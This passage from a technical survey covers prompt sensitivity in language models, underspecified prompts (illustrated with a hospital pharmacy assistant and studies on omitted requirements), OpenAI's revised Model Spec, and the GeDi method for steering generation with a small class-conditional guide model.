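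Four of the ten questions change between right and wrong from one phrasing to the other, but both phrasings score 70%. The standard deviation across phrasings is zero, so the model is perfectly stable by the measure that Hua and colleagues used.

The variance split gives a very different result on the same table, but both measures can be correct because they describe different things. The total variance is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. The four questions whose answers change each have a variance of 0.25 across the two phrasings, and the other six have none, so the variance due to the prompt is $0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.10$. That is 48% of the total, close to the share Romanou and colleagues report for most open-weight models.

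The human ratings in *Flaw or Artifact?* show that real models behave somewhat like this. For each of six datasets, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. The figure was 86% for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, but only 52% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Hua and colleagues take this as evidence of stability, but it also means that on 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. Rigid scoring cannot be the reason, because people marked these answers, and random sampling is unlikely to be, because the models always chose the most probable token. A question counts toward the 27% if even one of the 12 templates changes the result, so the figure is not the chance that any one rewording does so.

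The average score may be all that matters for a benchmark, but a pharmacist who asks a question once can get a wrong answer because of its wording, even if the average is stable across wordings.

Sadrieh measured how much of this variation depends on the particular pairing of template and question. Let $G$ be the gap between the best and worst templates' average scores on a dataset. Let $L$ be the average, over questions, of the gap between the best and worst scores on that question. The interaction fraction is

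$$\rho = 1 - \frac{G}{L}.$$

In the ten-question table, $G$ is 0 and $L$ is 0.4, so $\rho$ is 100%. Neither phrasing is better overall, and which one does better depends entirely on the question. If phrasing A had been right on three of the four disputed questions and B on the other one, A would have scored 80% and B 60%, so $G$ would be 0.2 and $\rho$ would be 50%.

Across 11 datasets and four fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, Sadrieh found that an average of 54% of the per-example variability came from how well a template suited a particular question, rather than from some templates being better throughout. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, the average was only 15%, because a few templates did badly on nearly every example. The share was also lower in larger models, falling from 66% in Qwen3-0.6B to 41% in Qwen3-8B.

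This limits how much a better prompt can help. A search that picks the template with the highest average score can avoid templates that do poorly on all questions, but there may be no single wording that suits every question.

### Why wording affects the answer

Two prompts that mean the same thing to a reader are still different inputs to the model. A typo can split a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens, each with its own hidden states. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) tried to explain mathematically how such differences affect the output.

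Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states that the two prompts produce at some layer, and let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability the model then gives to a next token $y$. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line near one point, gives

$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^\top (h_1 - h_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla_h \log \pi$ measures how quickly the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side can be no larger in size than

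$$\lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert.$$

If this product is close to zero, the two prompts must give the token nearly the same probability. The product could be that small because the hidden states are close together or because the output barely responds to changes in them.

Liu and Chu computed both factors in 11 models with up to 4 billion weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank too little to offset this growth, so the product rose. In an image classifier, by contrast, the layers moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together for much of the network. They argue that language models do not group prompts by meaning in this way, so the outputs can differ.

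In most of their tests, typos moved the hidden states furthest, followed by spacing and punctuation errors, and then paraphrases. This fits Brittlebench, where word-level changes did far more damage than paraphrases in most models.

The theory has weaknesses. A high upper bound allows a large change in the output but does not guarantee one. If the difference between the hidden states is at right angles to the gradient, the straight-line approximation predicts no change, however far apart the states are. The approximation is also reliable only for small differences, and a distance of 70 may not be small. Hidden states can grow longer as each layer adds to them, which would increase the distance between them even if their directions stayed equally similar. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu removed the effect of length before measuring.

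More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Liu and Chu ran one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with that of an equivalent prompt, and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer originally differed by 2.49 on average between the two prompts, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the difference to 1.66, and replacing it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, a factor of about 2. This shows that the difference in hidden states carries much of the effect to the output, but it does not show why training left that difference there.

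Some of the measured effect may again come from the form of the answer. Liu and Chu found that, in nine of the 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in logits than the question did. But some of their 12 templates end with "Answer:", which prompts the model to reply with a letter, while others end with the last option, after which a model might begin a sentence. The logit for "B" would differ between these two kinds of template even if the model answered correctly with both.

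Attention offers a more specific explanation for the effect of separators. Su and colleagues used a dictionary lookup task, in which the model must find the relevant entry among the examples in its prompt. With a good separator, attention heads gave significantly more weight to the tokens needed for the answer. A poor separator may make it harder for the model to tell where one example stops and the next begins. Stating in the prompt which character separates the examples raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's MMLU accuracy by 14.2 points. Developers who don't want to add such a statement can use a line break or an exclamation mark, both of which worked well as separators.

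Memorisation is another possible cause. If a benchmark question appeared in the training data, the model may do better on the original wording than on a paraphrase. Navarro Carranza suggests this as a reason for the drops on the science questions, but did not check whether the questions were in the models' training data. Memorisation would explain only losses on well-known test questions, not the effect of separators or padding.

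### Training on many phrasings

A model's maker can try to reduce sensitivity by fine-tuning on several phrasings of each example. This affects how reliably prompts work afterwards, although it is retraining rather than inference-time control. Sadrieh trained four Llama and Qwen models this way on 48 datasets with human-written templates, then tested them on 11 datasets of tasks not seen in training. The main score was Rouge-L, which measures how much of the reference answer appears in the model's answer in the same order.

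Training on a random mix of all the phrasings raised average scores on every model by 1.4 to 4.1 points over training on a single phrasing. In the two small models, answers to the same question also varied less as the number of phrasings used in training rose, with diminishing returns. But across all four models, mixing phrasings did not reliably make individual answers more consistent than other training methods did.

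One reason may be that different phrasings imply different changes to the model's weights. In Llama-3.2-1B, Sadrieh found that for 57% of the weights, at least two phrasings of the same examples implied changes in opposite directions. Averaging the changes across phrasings reduced their size by about a fifth.

Sadrieh therefore replaced the plain average with a method called Prompt-TIES. For each phrasing, it discards the smallest 20% of the proposed changes. For each weight, it finds the direction with the greater total support and averages only the changes in that direction. Prompt-TIES roughly halved the variation in scores on the same question in the two small models, but it reduced average accuracy in one of them, Llama-3.2-1B. It did not reduce average accuracy in the other, Qwen3-0.6B.

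The advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-weight models. Those models used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Sadrieh suggests that changes to these matrices do not line up well enough to combine weight by weight. Because model size and training method changed together, the experiment cannot show whether Prompt-TIES would work on a large model with full fine-tuning.

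An existing method that penalises inconsistency directly was less dependable. It adds a term to the loss that grows when the model's output probabilities differ between phrasings of the same example. This gave the best results of any method on Llama-3.1-8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than ordinary training on each dataset's first template. The gains in consistency on the training tasks did not carry over well to new tasks.

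After all of this training, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 34% of the average score in Llama-3.1-8B and 57% in Llama-3.2-1B. More consistent answers were also not always better. Sadrieh looked at six questions on which ordinary multi-phrasing training had left Llama-3.2-1B especially inconsistent. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template on four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

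## Why a new domain is hard to specify in a prompt

A prompt written for a new domain may leave out a requirement that matters, so that several incompatible behaviours all satisfy it. Researchers call this underspecification. It is a separate problem from prompt sensitivity, because a model that follows the prompt perfectly and gives the same answer to every paraphrase can still fail. Rewording the existing instructions does not supply the missing one.

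### A hospital pharmacy assistant

Suppose a developer with no medical training builds an assistant that answers questions about medicines from a hospital's doctors and nurses. The developer might write this system prompt:

> Answer questions from hospital staff about medicines. Be accurate and concise. Cite a source for any dose you give. If you are not sure, say so.

A doctor asks an assistant for the usual dose of gabapentin, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain. The assistant could give the standard adult dose with a reference, or it could ask how well the patient's kidneys work. The kidneys remove gabapentin from the body, so the drug can build up in a patient with kidney disease. Both responses satisfy the prompt, but the standard dose could harm such a patient.

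When pharmacists review a prescription, they check whether the medicine suits the condition, whether the dose is right and whether it interacts with other medicines, among other things, as *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* describes. A pharmacist would therefore add a good deal to the developer's prompt. Some additions apply to every answer, such as writing "micrograms" in full, because a hurried reader can mistake the abbreviation for milligrams, or consulting the hospital's own list of approved medicines before a general reference. Many others apply only in some cases:

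| When the question involves | The answer should |
|---|---|
| A medicine that the kidneys remove | Ask about kidney function before giving a dose |
| A child | Work out the dose from body weight and check it against the adult maximum |
| Methotrexate tablets for arthritis | State that the dose is weekly, since taking it daily can kill |
| A feeding tube | Warn against crushing slow-release tablets, which would release the whole dose at once |
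| A penicillin allergy | Check for penicillins inside products with unfamiliar names |
| Warfarin and a new antibiotic | Warn of the interaction and suggest an earlier blood test |

The doctor's question is incomplete too, because it omits the patient's kidney function. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes missing facts from ambiguity. The text of an ambiguous request supports several readings, while a request with a missing fact looks complete. A model can assume a value without mentioning it, and every later answer in a long conversation then depends on that assumption. The developer could instruct the assistant to ask for the missing fact, but only if the developer knows that it matters.

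### How often models meet requirements nobody stated

Models meet some requirements without being told to, and *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measures how often. The study uses 20 requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. Of the 60 requirements, 21 came from published prompts, 14 from asking GPT-4o what might go wrong, and 25 from GPT-4o's analysis of faulty outputs. Human annotators helped choose which to keep.

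Each test prompt stated ten of a task's 20 requirements, rotated so that each requirement appeared in half the prompts. A short program or an LLM judge then checked each answer against all 20. A person reviewed 1,095 of the LLM judge's verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them.

The models were GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and o3-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Accuracy, the share of answers that met a requirement, was 22.6% lower on average when the prompt left the requirement out, and the largest drop was 93.1%. But in 41.1% of cases the model met the omitted requirement anyway, which Yang and colleagues defined as an accuracy of at least 98%. The rate depended heavily on the kind of requirement:

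| Kind of requirement | Met although the prompt omitted it |
|---|---|
| Applies to every input | 53.2% |
| Applies only to some inputs | 22.9% |
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Taken from published prompts | 65.2% |
| Suggested by GPT-4o | 40.0% |
| Found by analysing faulty outputs | 21.5% |

Models did best on common conventions, such as opening with a summary, and much worse on conditional requirements, such as warning about the weather when it could spoil a planned activity. Prompt writers seem to focus on the wrong requirements, since models already met most of those in the published prompts by default, and only three of the 21 were conditional. The low rate for requirements drawn from faulty outputs is less surprising, because GPT-4o derived them from mistakes that smaller models had made.

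The figure for conditional requirements is probably too generous, because the judge counted a requirement as met whenever it did not apply. If one pharmacy question in a hundred involved feeding tubes, an assistant that got all of those questions wrong would still score 99% on the feeding-tube requirement, which would then count as met.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on lesson planning and health advice. Across the two tasks, accuracy was 83.6% for stated requirements and 59.5% for omitted ones. Models met only 25.1% of omitted requirements without being told to. Of the 20 health requirements, 13 were conditional, such as explaining when a patient should stop treating a problem at home and see a doctor. The published figures combine the two tasks, so it is unclear whether health advice was harder.

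A developer who relies on a model's defaults also takes a risk with each update. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. Among requirements omitted from the prompt, 5.9% lost more than 20% of their accuracy after an update, almost twice the rate for stated ones. When OpenAI replaced the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the August version, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. An assistant might mention for months, without being told to, that methotrexate is a weekly medicine, and then stop after an update that the hospital did not choose.

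Accuracy on omitted requirements also varied more when the rest of the prompt changed, with a standard deviation of 8.9% across prompts, more than double that for stated requirements. Removing requirements that conflicted with one another widened the gap, leaving standard deviations of over 7% for omitted requirements and 0.8% for stated ones.

### Why testing misses the gaps

Developers usually find a missing requirement by reading outputs until one looks wrong. Yang and colleagues calculate how many they would have to read. Let $p_r$ be the chance that a requirement is relevant to an example, $p_v$ the chance that the model then violates it, and $p_n$ the chance that the reader notices. To find the problem with probability $P$, the reader needs

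$$N = \frac{\log(1 - P)}{\log(1 - p_r\, p_v\, p_n)}$$

examples, assuming they are independent. A requirement that is relevant to 20% of examples, violated half the time and always noticed takes 29 examples to find with 95% probability.

Errors in rare cases take far more answers to find. Suppose one pharmacy question in 200 involves a feeding tube, the assistant gets half of these wrong, and a pharmacist notices 80% of the errors. The pharmacist would have to read about 1,500 answers for a 95% chance of noticing at least one error. A developer without medical training who noticed 10% of the errors would have to read about 12,000, and would never find an error they could not recognise, however many answers they read.

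An easier test is to run the same prompt many times and see whether the answers disagree, which may reveal a gap, but matching answers are only weak evidence that the prompt is complete. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 on coding problems with information missing, and found that a model can settle on one wrong interpretation without any sign that the description was incomplete.

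A developer could also ask a model what the prompt leaves out. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) tried this on the documents that define how devices communicate. The strongest GPT-5.4 model found roughly a third of the gaps that involved several steps of a procedure when it was only asked to list gaps, while the weakest model in the family found about half of them when it worked within a structured pipeline. A systematic search seems to help more than a stronger model here, but someone has to design it for each kind of document.

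### Why writing everything down is not the cure

A pharmacist could try to put every rule in the prompt, but models follow rules less reliably as the list grows. Yang and colleagues found that models met 98.7% of requirements when each prompt stated only one. When the prompt stated 19, average accuracy on those requirements fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. In a repeat of the experiment on health advice and lesson planning, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 78.5%.

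Some of the loss comes from conflicts between requirements. In about 11% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered accuracy on the other by more than 5%. Describing a program's error handling, for example, makes an explanation harder for a beginner to follow. In the pharmacy prompt, "be concise" similarly conflicts with a growing list of warnings. But accuracy also fell on requirements with no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's accuracy on using analogies and examples dropped by 81.3% when the prompt contained 19 requirements.

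Yang and colleagues therefore tried two ways of choosing and presenting requirements, starting from prompts that stated 19 each. The first adapted COPRO, an existing program for automatic prompt search. Ordinary COPRO used a general rating from 1 to 10, while the adapted version used average accuracy over the full list of requirements. The other method left the wording alone and searched for the best subset to include:

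$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \{0,1\}^n} f(r),$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if the prompt states requirement $i$ and 0 if it does not, and $f$ is average accuracy over all the requirements, stated or not. Nineteen requirements allow more than 500,000 subsets, so the program used the results of earlier trials to decide which to try next. Both methods had a budget of nine prompts. These are the average accuracies for Llama-3.3-70B, in percent:

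| Task | Original prompt | Ordinary COPRO | COPRO scored on requirements | Best subset found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining code | 75.4 | 80.4 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| Travel advice | 80.3 | 78.5 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Product descriptions | 83.5 | 86.8 | 91.3 | 92.2 |

The two requirements-aware methods gained 4.8 points on average over the original prompts. Choosing a subset also shortened the prompts by more than 40%, which supports the idea that many instructions were redundant. But the gain was under one point on travel advice, the task most like answering staff questions in a hospital. Some of COPRO's improvement may come from more evaluation. On code explanation, ordinary COPRO came within 0.2% of the adapted version when it had 60 attempts instead of nine, at the same cost.

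Both methods start from a list of known requirements and a working judge for each. They could help a pharmacist decide which rules to put in the prompt, but not find a rule that nobody has listed. Yang and colleagues also suggest dividing requirements among the parts of a larger system. For instance, a hospital could send questions about children to a separate prompt with its own rules, if the system could reliably recognise those questions.

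### Studies in medicine, research and law

Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested how medical questions respond to rewording. The experiment used 100 questions from MedMCQA, a large set of multiple-choice medical questions, and five older models. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 are general models, while BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT are adapted to medicine. Lexical changes replaced medical terms with supposed synonyms, such as "fever" with "pyrexia", and syntactic changes rearranged sentences or substituted related phrases. The table gives the range across the five models:

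| Version of the question | Valid responses | Valid responses that followed the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.1–99.4% | 97.5–99.3% |
| Lexical changes | 95.7–96.3% | 94.9–96.7% |
| Syntactic changes | 93.2–94.8% | 90.1–95.3% |

Medical training gave no clear protection against rewording. Syntactic changes reduced valid responses by 5.8 points in BioLlama3 and 4.6 in Llama 3, although BioLlama3's score for following instructions fell slightly less. Alkaeed warns of wrong dosages and other dangerous advice, but the table does not count such errors, and it is unclear whether a "valid" response had to be correct. Some rewordings also changed the meaning, such as one that replaced "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope".

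Alkaeed's experiment measures sensitivity to wording in a specialist domain, since the reworded questions were meant to keep all the information. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, directly tested the effect of leaving information out. They studied deep research agents, which search the literature over many steps and write a long report with citations.

One study examined what people leave out of their questions, using two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science. In 176 cases, a researcher reworded a question after seeing an answer and added missing information. The original question lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or population, in 45% of these cases, a technical term in 37% and a preference about the answer in 33%. Some questions lacked more than one of these.

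Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three research benchmarks. One edit replaced the name of a class of anti-inflammatory drugs with "pain relievers". Three agents answered both versions of each question: GPT-5.4 with search tools and two smaller models trained for research, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged every answer against the needs expressed in the complete question.

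Removing the scope or a technical term from a question significantly lowered the scores for most agents and benchmarks. Removing preferences usually had a smaller effect, but far fewer questions contained them, so the tests were less able to detect an effect. The share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly, so a reader who checked the references would find little wrong even if the report answered a different question.

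Some drop in the scores was inevitable, because even a human expert cannot know that a question about a treatment was meant to cover only one country. But an expert could ask, and the agents seldom did. Most often they answered without mentioning that anything was missing. When they did mention it, they usually stated an assumption and answered anyway. Answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than the others in three of four conditions, perhaps because the agents mainly detected severe gaps.

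*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without a lawyer may leave facts out of a prompt because they do not know which ones matter. For example, a tenant facing eviction may not mention a missed deadline, which a lawyer would ask about, because the tenant does not know it exists.

### What remains hard when experts write the prompt

An expert can add the rules that an outsider misses, but experts don't have a written rule for every standard they apply. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* describes manual review as highly dependent on pharmacists' skill and experience, with standards enforced inconsistently. A pharmacist may see at a glance that a prescription looks odd but struggle to explain why, and a colleague may disagree. A prompt that records only the first pharmacist's view leaves out the colleague's, even though neither has been shown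 to be right.

Specialist terms can leave choices unstated. "Adjust the dose for kidney function" is clear to a pharmacist, but the different ways to estimate kidney function can lead to different doses. The hospital may have settled on one method that its staff never think to mention. Avoiding technical terms doesn't solve this, because Wen and colleagues found that vaguer words made answers worse.

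A prompt can also lack facts the assistant needs. The instruction "Check for interactions" does not include the patient's current medicines, the products the hospital stocks or the contents of a safety notice issued last week. The developer has to put this information in the prompt or connect the assistant to records that contain it.

Experts also need a reliable way to score the results. Yang and colleagues had to refine their judges' instructions until the verdicts matched those of humans, and people can check a travel itinerary more easily than a drug dose. Alkaeed partly used a simpler measure, how similar two texts are in meaning, and acknowledges that it may overlook a negation, a time limit or the stage of a disease. "Give with food" and "do not give with food" could therefore score as nearly identical.

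### Whether stronger models can fill the gaps

Stronger models infer more of what people want, so some of these gaps may close as models improve. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, o3-mini met 44.7% of omitted requirements, about a fifth more than Llama-3.3-70B did. The models available in late 2026 are much more capable than either, and could well respond to a question about gabapentin by asking about the kidneys.

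OpenAI relies on this kind of judgment in its revised Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions do not cover. The revised spec also asks models to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and follow relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Both requirements would favour checking the patient's kidney function.

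*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's warning that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases people did not anticipate, while one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. The model should ask for clarification where needed or offer a safer alternative, and the same applies to a developer's instructions.

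How much this helps depends on whether the model could infer the missing requirement from its training and the conversation. The effect of kidney disease on gabapentin is in textbooks. But each hospital decides which of two equivalent medicines it prefers, and whether a nurse may act on an answer before a doctor approves it. Without asking, a stronger model has no better way to find out these decisions than a weaker one.

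The evidence so far on whether models will ask for missing information is discouraging. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites work by Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) in which training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining questions they could not properly answer. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the two research-trained agents beat GPT-5.4 on complete questions, but their scores generally dropped more when information was missing. Their scores also had further to fall, so this does not prove that they were worse at guessing.

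Models can ask better questions when told what to ask about. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) used an automatic search to write guidelines on what a prompt for a given task should contain. When models used these guidelines to request missing information, their success rate on incomplete programming problems rose by 33 points and their accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems by 14. The paper also found that little of the loss from underspecified prompts could be recovered without information from the user. For example, a guideline can lead the assistant to ask which medicines the hospital stocks, but someone at the hospital still has to answer.

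*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples for having obvious answers, which teach a model little about difficult cases. The revision changed some default behaviours and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. Once OpenAI trains models on it, a pharmacy whose prompt does not specify tone or layout would need to retest its assistant.

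## GeDi: guiding each token with a smaller model

GeDi, short for "generative discriminator", steers a large language model using labelled examples instead of an instruction. A pharmacist can therefore label an answer as bad without being able to explain why it looks wrong. A developer trains a small language model, the guide, on two kinds of labelled text, then uses its predictions to adjust the larger model's next-token probabilities. The larger model's weights stay frozen. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues introduced the method in a 2020 preprint, *GeDi*, and formally published it in November 2021.

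### Models that write to a label

The guide is a class-conditional language model, which means a model trained to write text of the kind named by a label, called a control code. An influential early example is CTRL, which has 1.63 billion weights. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained it on 140 gigabytes of text and labelled that text by its source, so nobody had to mark it by hand. Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, the books of Project Gutenberg and 45 Reddit forums all supplied codes. A program put the code for the source at the start of each training sequence, and CTRL learned to predict the next token with the code in view:

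$$P_\theta(x_{1:T} \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $c$ for the control code and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$.

Changing the code changes how CTRL continues the same words. After the code "Horror", the opening "A knife" led to a scene with a scream and a weeping spider. After "Reviews", it led to a satisfied customer's review and a rating of 4.0. A developer can add more codes to narrow the result, such as one that sets a review's rating. Keskar and colleagues also put web addresses in front of some training documents, and CTRL learned the link between addresses and text well enough that an invented address could set the topic or even the date.

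A control code that names a source also brings in that source's other typical features. For example, a user can ask CTRL for a highly rated review to get cheerful text, but CTRL learned about ratings from product reviews, so the code also pushes the text towards products. When Krause and colleagues prompted CTRL with the openings of book chapters, it controlled the tone poorly and tended to write Amazon reviews.

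They had the same problem with their own model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 345 million weights that they fine-tuned on film reviews, using one code for positive reviews and another for negative ones. The model could write a film review in either tone, but it tended to turn prompts on other subjects into film reviews too. Every positive text in its training data was also about a film, and next-token training did not push it to separate tone from subject.

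### From two predictions to a class probability

GeDi keeps this small model but uses it only to estimate which class a text belongs to. A larger model, trained on much more than film reviews, generates the text.

A class-conditional model can classify text if a program runs its predictions in reverse. Keskar and colleagues did this with CTRL to find which part of the training data a given passage most resembled. The calculation relies on Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a text given a class into the probability of a class given the text. Let $c$ be the code the developer wants and $\bar c$ the opposite code. Then

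$$P_\theta(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\, P_\theta(x_{1:t} \mid c)}{P(c)\, P_\theta(x_{1:t} \mid c) + P(\bar c)\, P_\theta(x_{1:t} \mid \bar c)}.$$

The priors $P(c)$ and $P(\bar c)$ are the probabilities of the two classes before anyone sees the text. If they are equal, they cancel, and only the ratio between the two text probabilities matters. A passage three times as likely under the positive code as under the negative one then has a 75% probability of being positive.

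GeDi applies this rule to every possible next token. The larger model has written the tokens $x_{<t}$, and the question is how positive the text would be with each candidate $x_t$ added. The probability of the longer text is the probability of the text so far multiplied by that of the new token:

$$P_\theta(x_{1:t} \mid c) = P_\theta(x_{<t} \mid c)\; P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c).$$

The program already has the first factor from earlier steps. It gets the second by running the guide on the text with the code $c$ in front, and it gets the matching value for the other class by running the guide again with $\bar c$ in front.

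These two passes replace the tens of thousands that an ordinary classifier would need to choose each token. A classifier returns one class probability per text, so it would have to run once for every token in GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, with that token added to the text. A 100-token passage would take about five million runs. A language model's output layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so one pass under each code provides all the numbers that Bayes' rule needs. The guide runs 200 times for the same passage, and the rest is arithmetic on the two lists of probabilities.

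### Correcting for length

The plain form of Bayes' rule becomes overconfident on long texts, because small differences multiply. Suppose each of the first 100 tokens is only 10% more likely under the positive code. The odds that the text is positive are then $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000 to 1. If the next word is "dreadful", and the guide assigns it six times the probability in a negative text, the odds fall to about 2,300 to 1. The probability that the text is positive is still above 99.9%, so the guide scores "dreadful" and "wonderful" almost equally.

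Krause and colleagues therefore normalise by length. With equal priors, the class probability becomes

$$P_\theta(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P_\theta(x_{1:t} \mid c)^{\alpha/t}}{P_\theta(x_{1:t} \mid c)^{\alpha/t} + P_\theta(x_{1:t} \mid \bar c)^{\alpha/t}}.$$

The exponent $1/t$ turns the product over all tokens into a per-token average. The scale $\alpha$, which is learned along with the guide's weights, determines how strongly a given average difference counts.

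With $\alpha = 1$, the text in the example has a class probability of 52.8% if the next word is "wonderful" and 51.9% if it is "dreadful". The next step of the method raises the class probability to a power, which magnifies this small difference. At a power of 30, "wonderful" gets 66% more weight than "dreadful". Without length normalisation, the advantage would be about 1%.

### Reweighting the larger model

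The program multiplies the larger model's probability for each token by the class probability raised to the power $\omega$:

$$P_w(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) \;\propto\; P_{\text{LM}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; P_\theta(c \mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}.$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the program then rescales the results to add up to 1. At $\omega = 0$ the guide has no effect, and higher values give it more influence. In the terms used earlier for decoding-time interventions, GeDi adds an offset of $\omega \log P_\theta(c \mid x_{1:t})$ to each logit. This offset is never positive, because a probability cannot exceed 1. GeDi lowers the logits of nearly all tokens, and the tokens it lowers least gain probability after rescaling.

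A fixed offset on "dull" suppresses the word in every context. GeDi recomputes its offsets at every step from the text so far, so it can allow "dull" after "The plot was anything but", where the word is part of a compliment.

The last step removes some tokens. GeDi ranks the vocabulary by class probability and takes tokens from the top until they account for at least a share $\rho$ of the reweighted probability. It also keeps any token whose class probability is above a threshold $\tau$, since a token that clearly fits the desired class needs no filtering. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities before sampling.

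### A worked example

Suppose the larger model is continuing "The journey was" and choosing from only four words. The developer wants a positive tone and uses a guide trained on film reviews. The priors are equal, this is the first token the guide scores, $\alpha = 1$ and $\omega = 2$. The guide's probabilities for the four words do not add up to 1 because it also assigns probability to other words.

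| Next word | Larger model | Guide, positive code | Guide, negative code | Class probability | Larger model × class probability² | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.857 | 0.0735 | 29% |
| dreadful | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.143 | 0.0041 | 1.6% |
| cinematic | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.500 | 0.0025 | 1% |
| long | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.1725 | 68% |

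For "wonderful", the class probability is $0.12 / (0.12 + 0.02) = 0.857$. Squaring it gives 0.735, and multiplying by the larger model's 0.10 gives 0.0735. Dividing that by the sum of all four products, 0.2526, gives "wonderful" a final probability of 29%.

The guide has made "wonderful" 18 times as likely as "dreadful", when before it was only half as likely. The neutral word "long" is still the most probable.

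"Cinematic" shows why the method compares two codes. The guide gives it a probability of 0.30, the highest of the four, because film reviewers use the word often. If the guide generated the text itself, "cinematic" would be two and a half times as likely as "wonderful". But good and bad reviews contain it equally often in this example, so it doesn't indicate tone and its class probability is one half. Its probability of being the next word is 1% both before and after guidance.

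Multiplying the larger model's probabilities by the guide's positive predictions alone would have raised "cinematic" from 1% to 5.6%, and a few hundred tokens chosen this way could have produced a film review.

With $\rho = 0.98$ and $\tau = 0.8$, the filter removes only "dreadful" from the four words. With $\rho = 0.2$ and the same $\tau$, it keeps only "wonderful", because that word reaches the required share by itself and no other word has a class probability above 0.8. The model would then have to write "wonderful", although it originally gave "long" a probability of 69%. Such strong control can easily make text less natural.

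### Training the guide

Ordinary next-token training produces a usable guide, but it does little to make the guide a good classifier. For $N$ labelled texts, where text $i$ has $T_i$ tokens and the code $c^{(i)}$, the generative loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_g = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log P_\theta\big(x_t^{(i)} \mid x_{<t}^{(i)}, c^{(i)}\big).$$

A model can reduce this loss a lot while barely using the code, because most words in a review are about equally likely whether or not the reviewer liked the film. Suppose the average loss per token on a positive review is 3.00 under the correct code and 3.02 under the wrong one. With $\alpha = 1$, the guide gives the correct class a probability of only 50.5%. Doubling the difference between the two losses would make the guide more useful, but might reduce the generative loss by less than 1%.

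Krause and colleagues add a discriminative loss, which directly penalises the guide for giving the correct class a low probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_d = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_\theta\big(c^{(i)} \mid x_{1:T_i}^{(i)}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lambda \mathcal{L}_g + (1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_d.$$

The setting $\lambda$ balances generative and discriminative training. At $\lambda = 1$ the training is purely generative. Lower values put more weight on distinguishing the classes, which requires running each training text through the guide under both codes.

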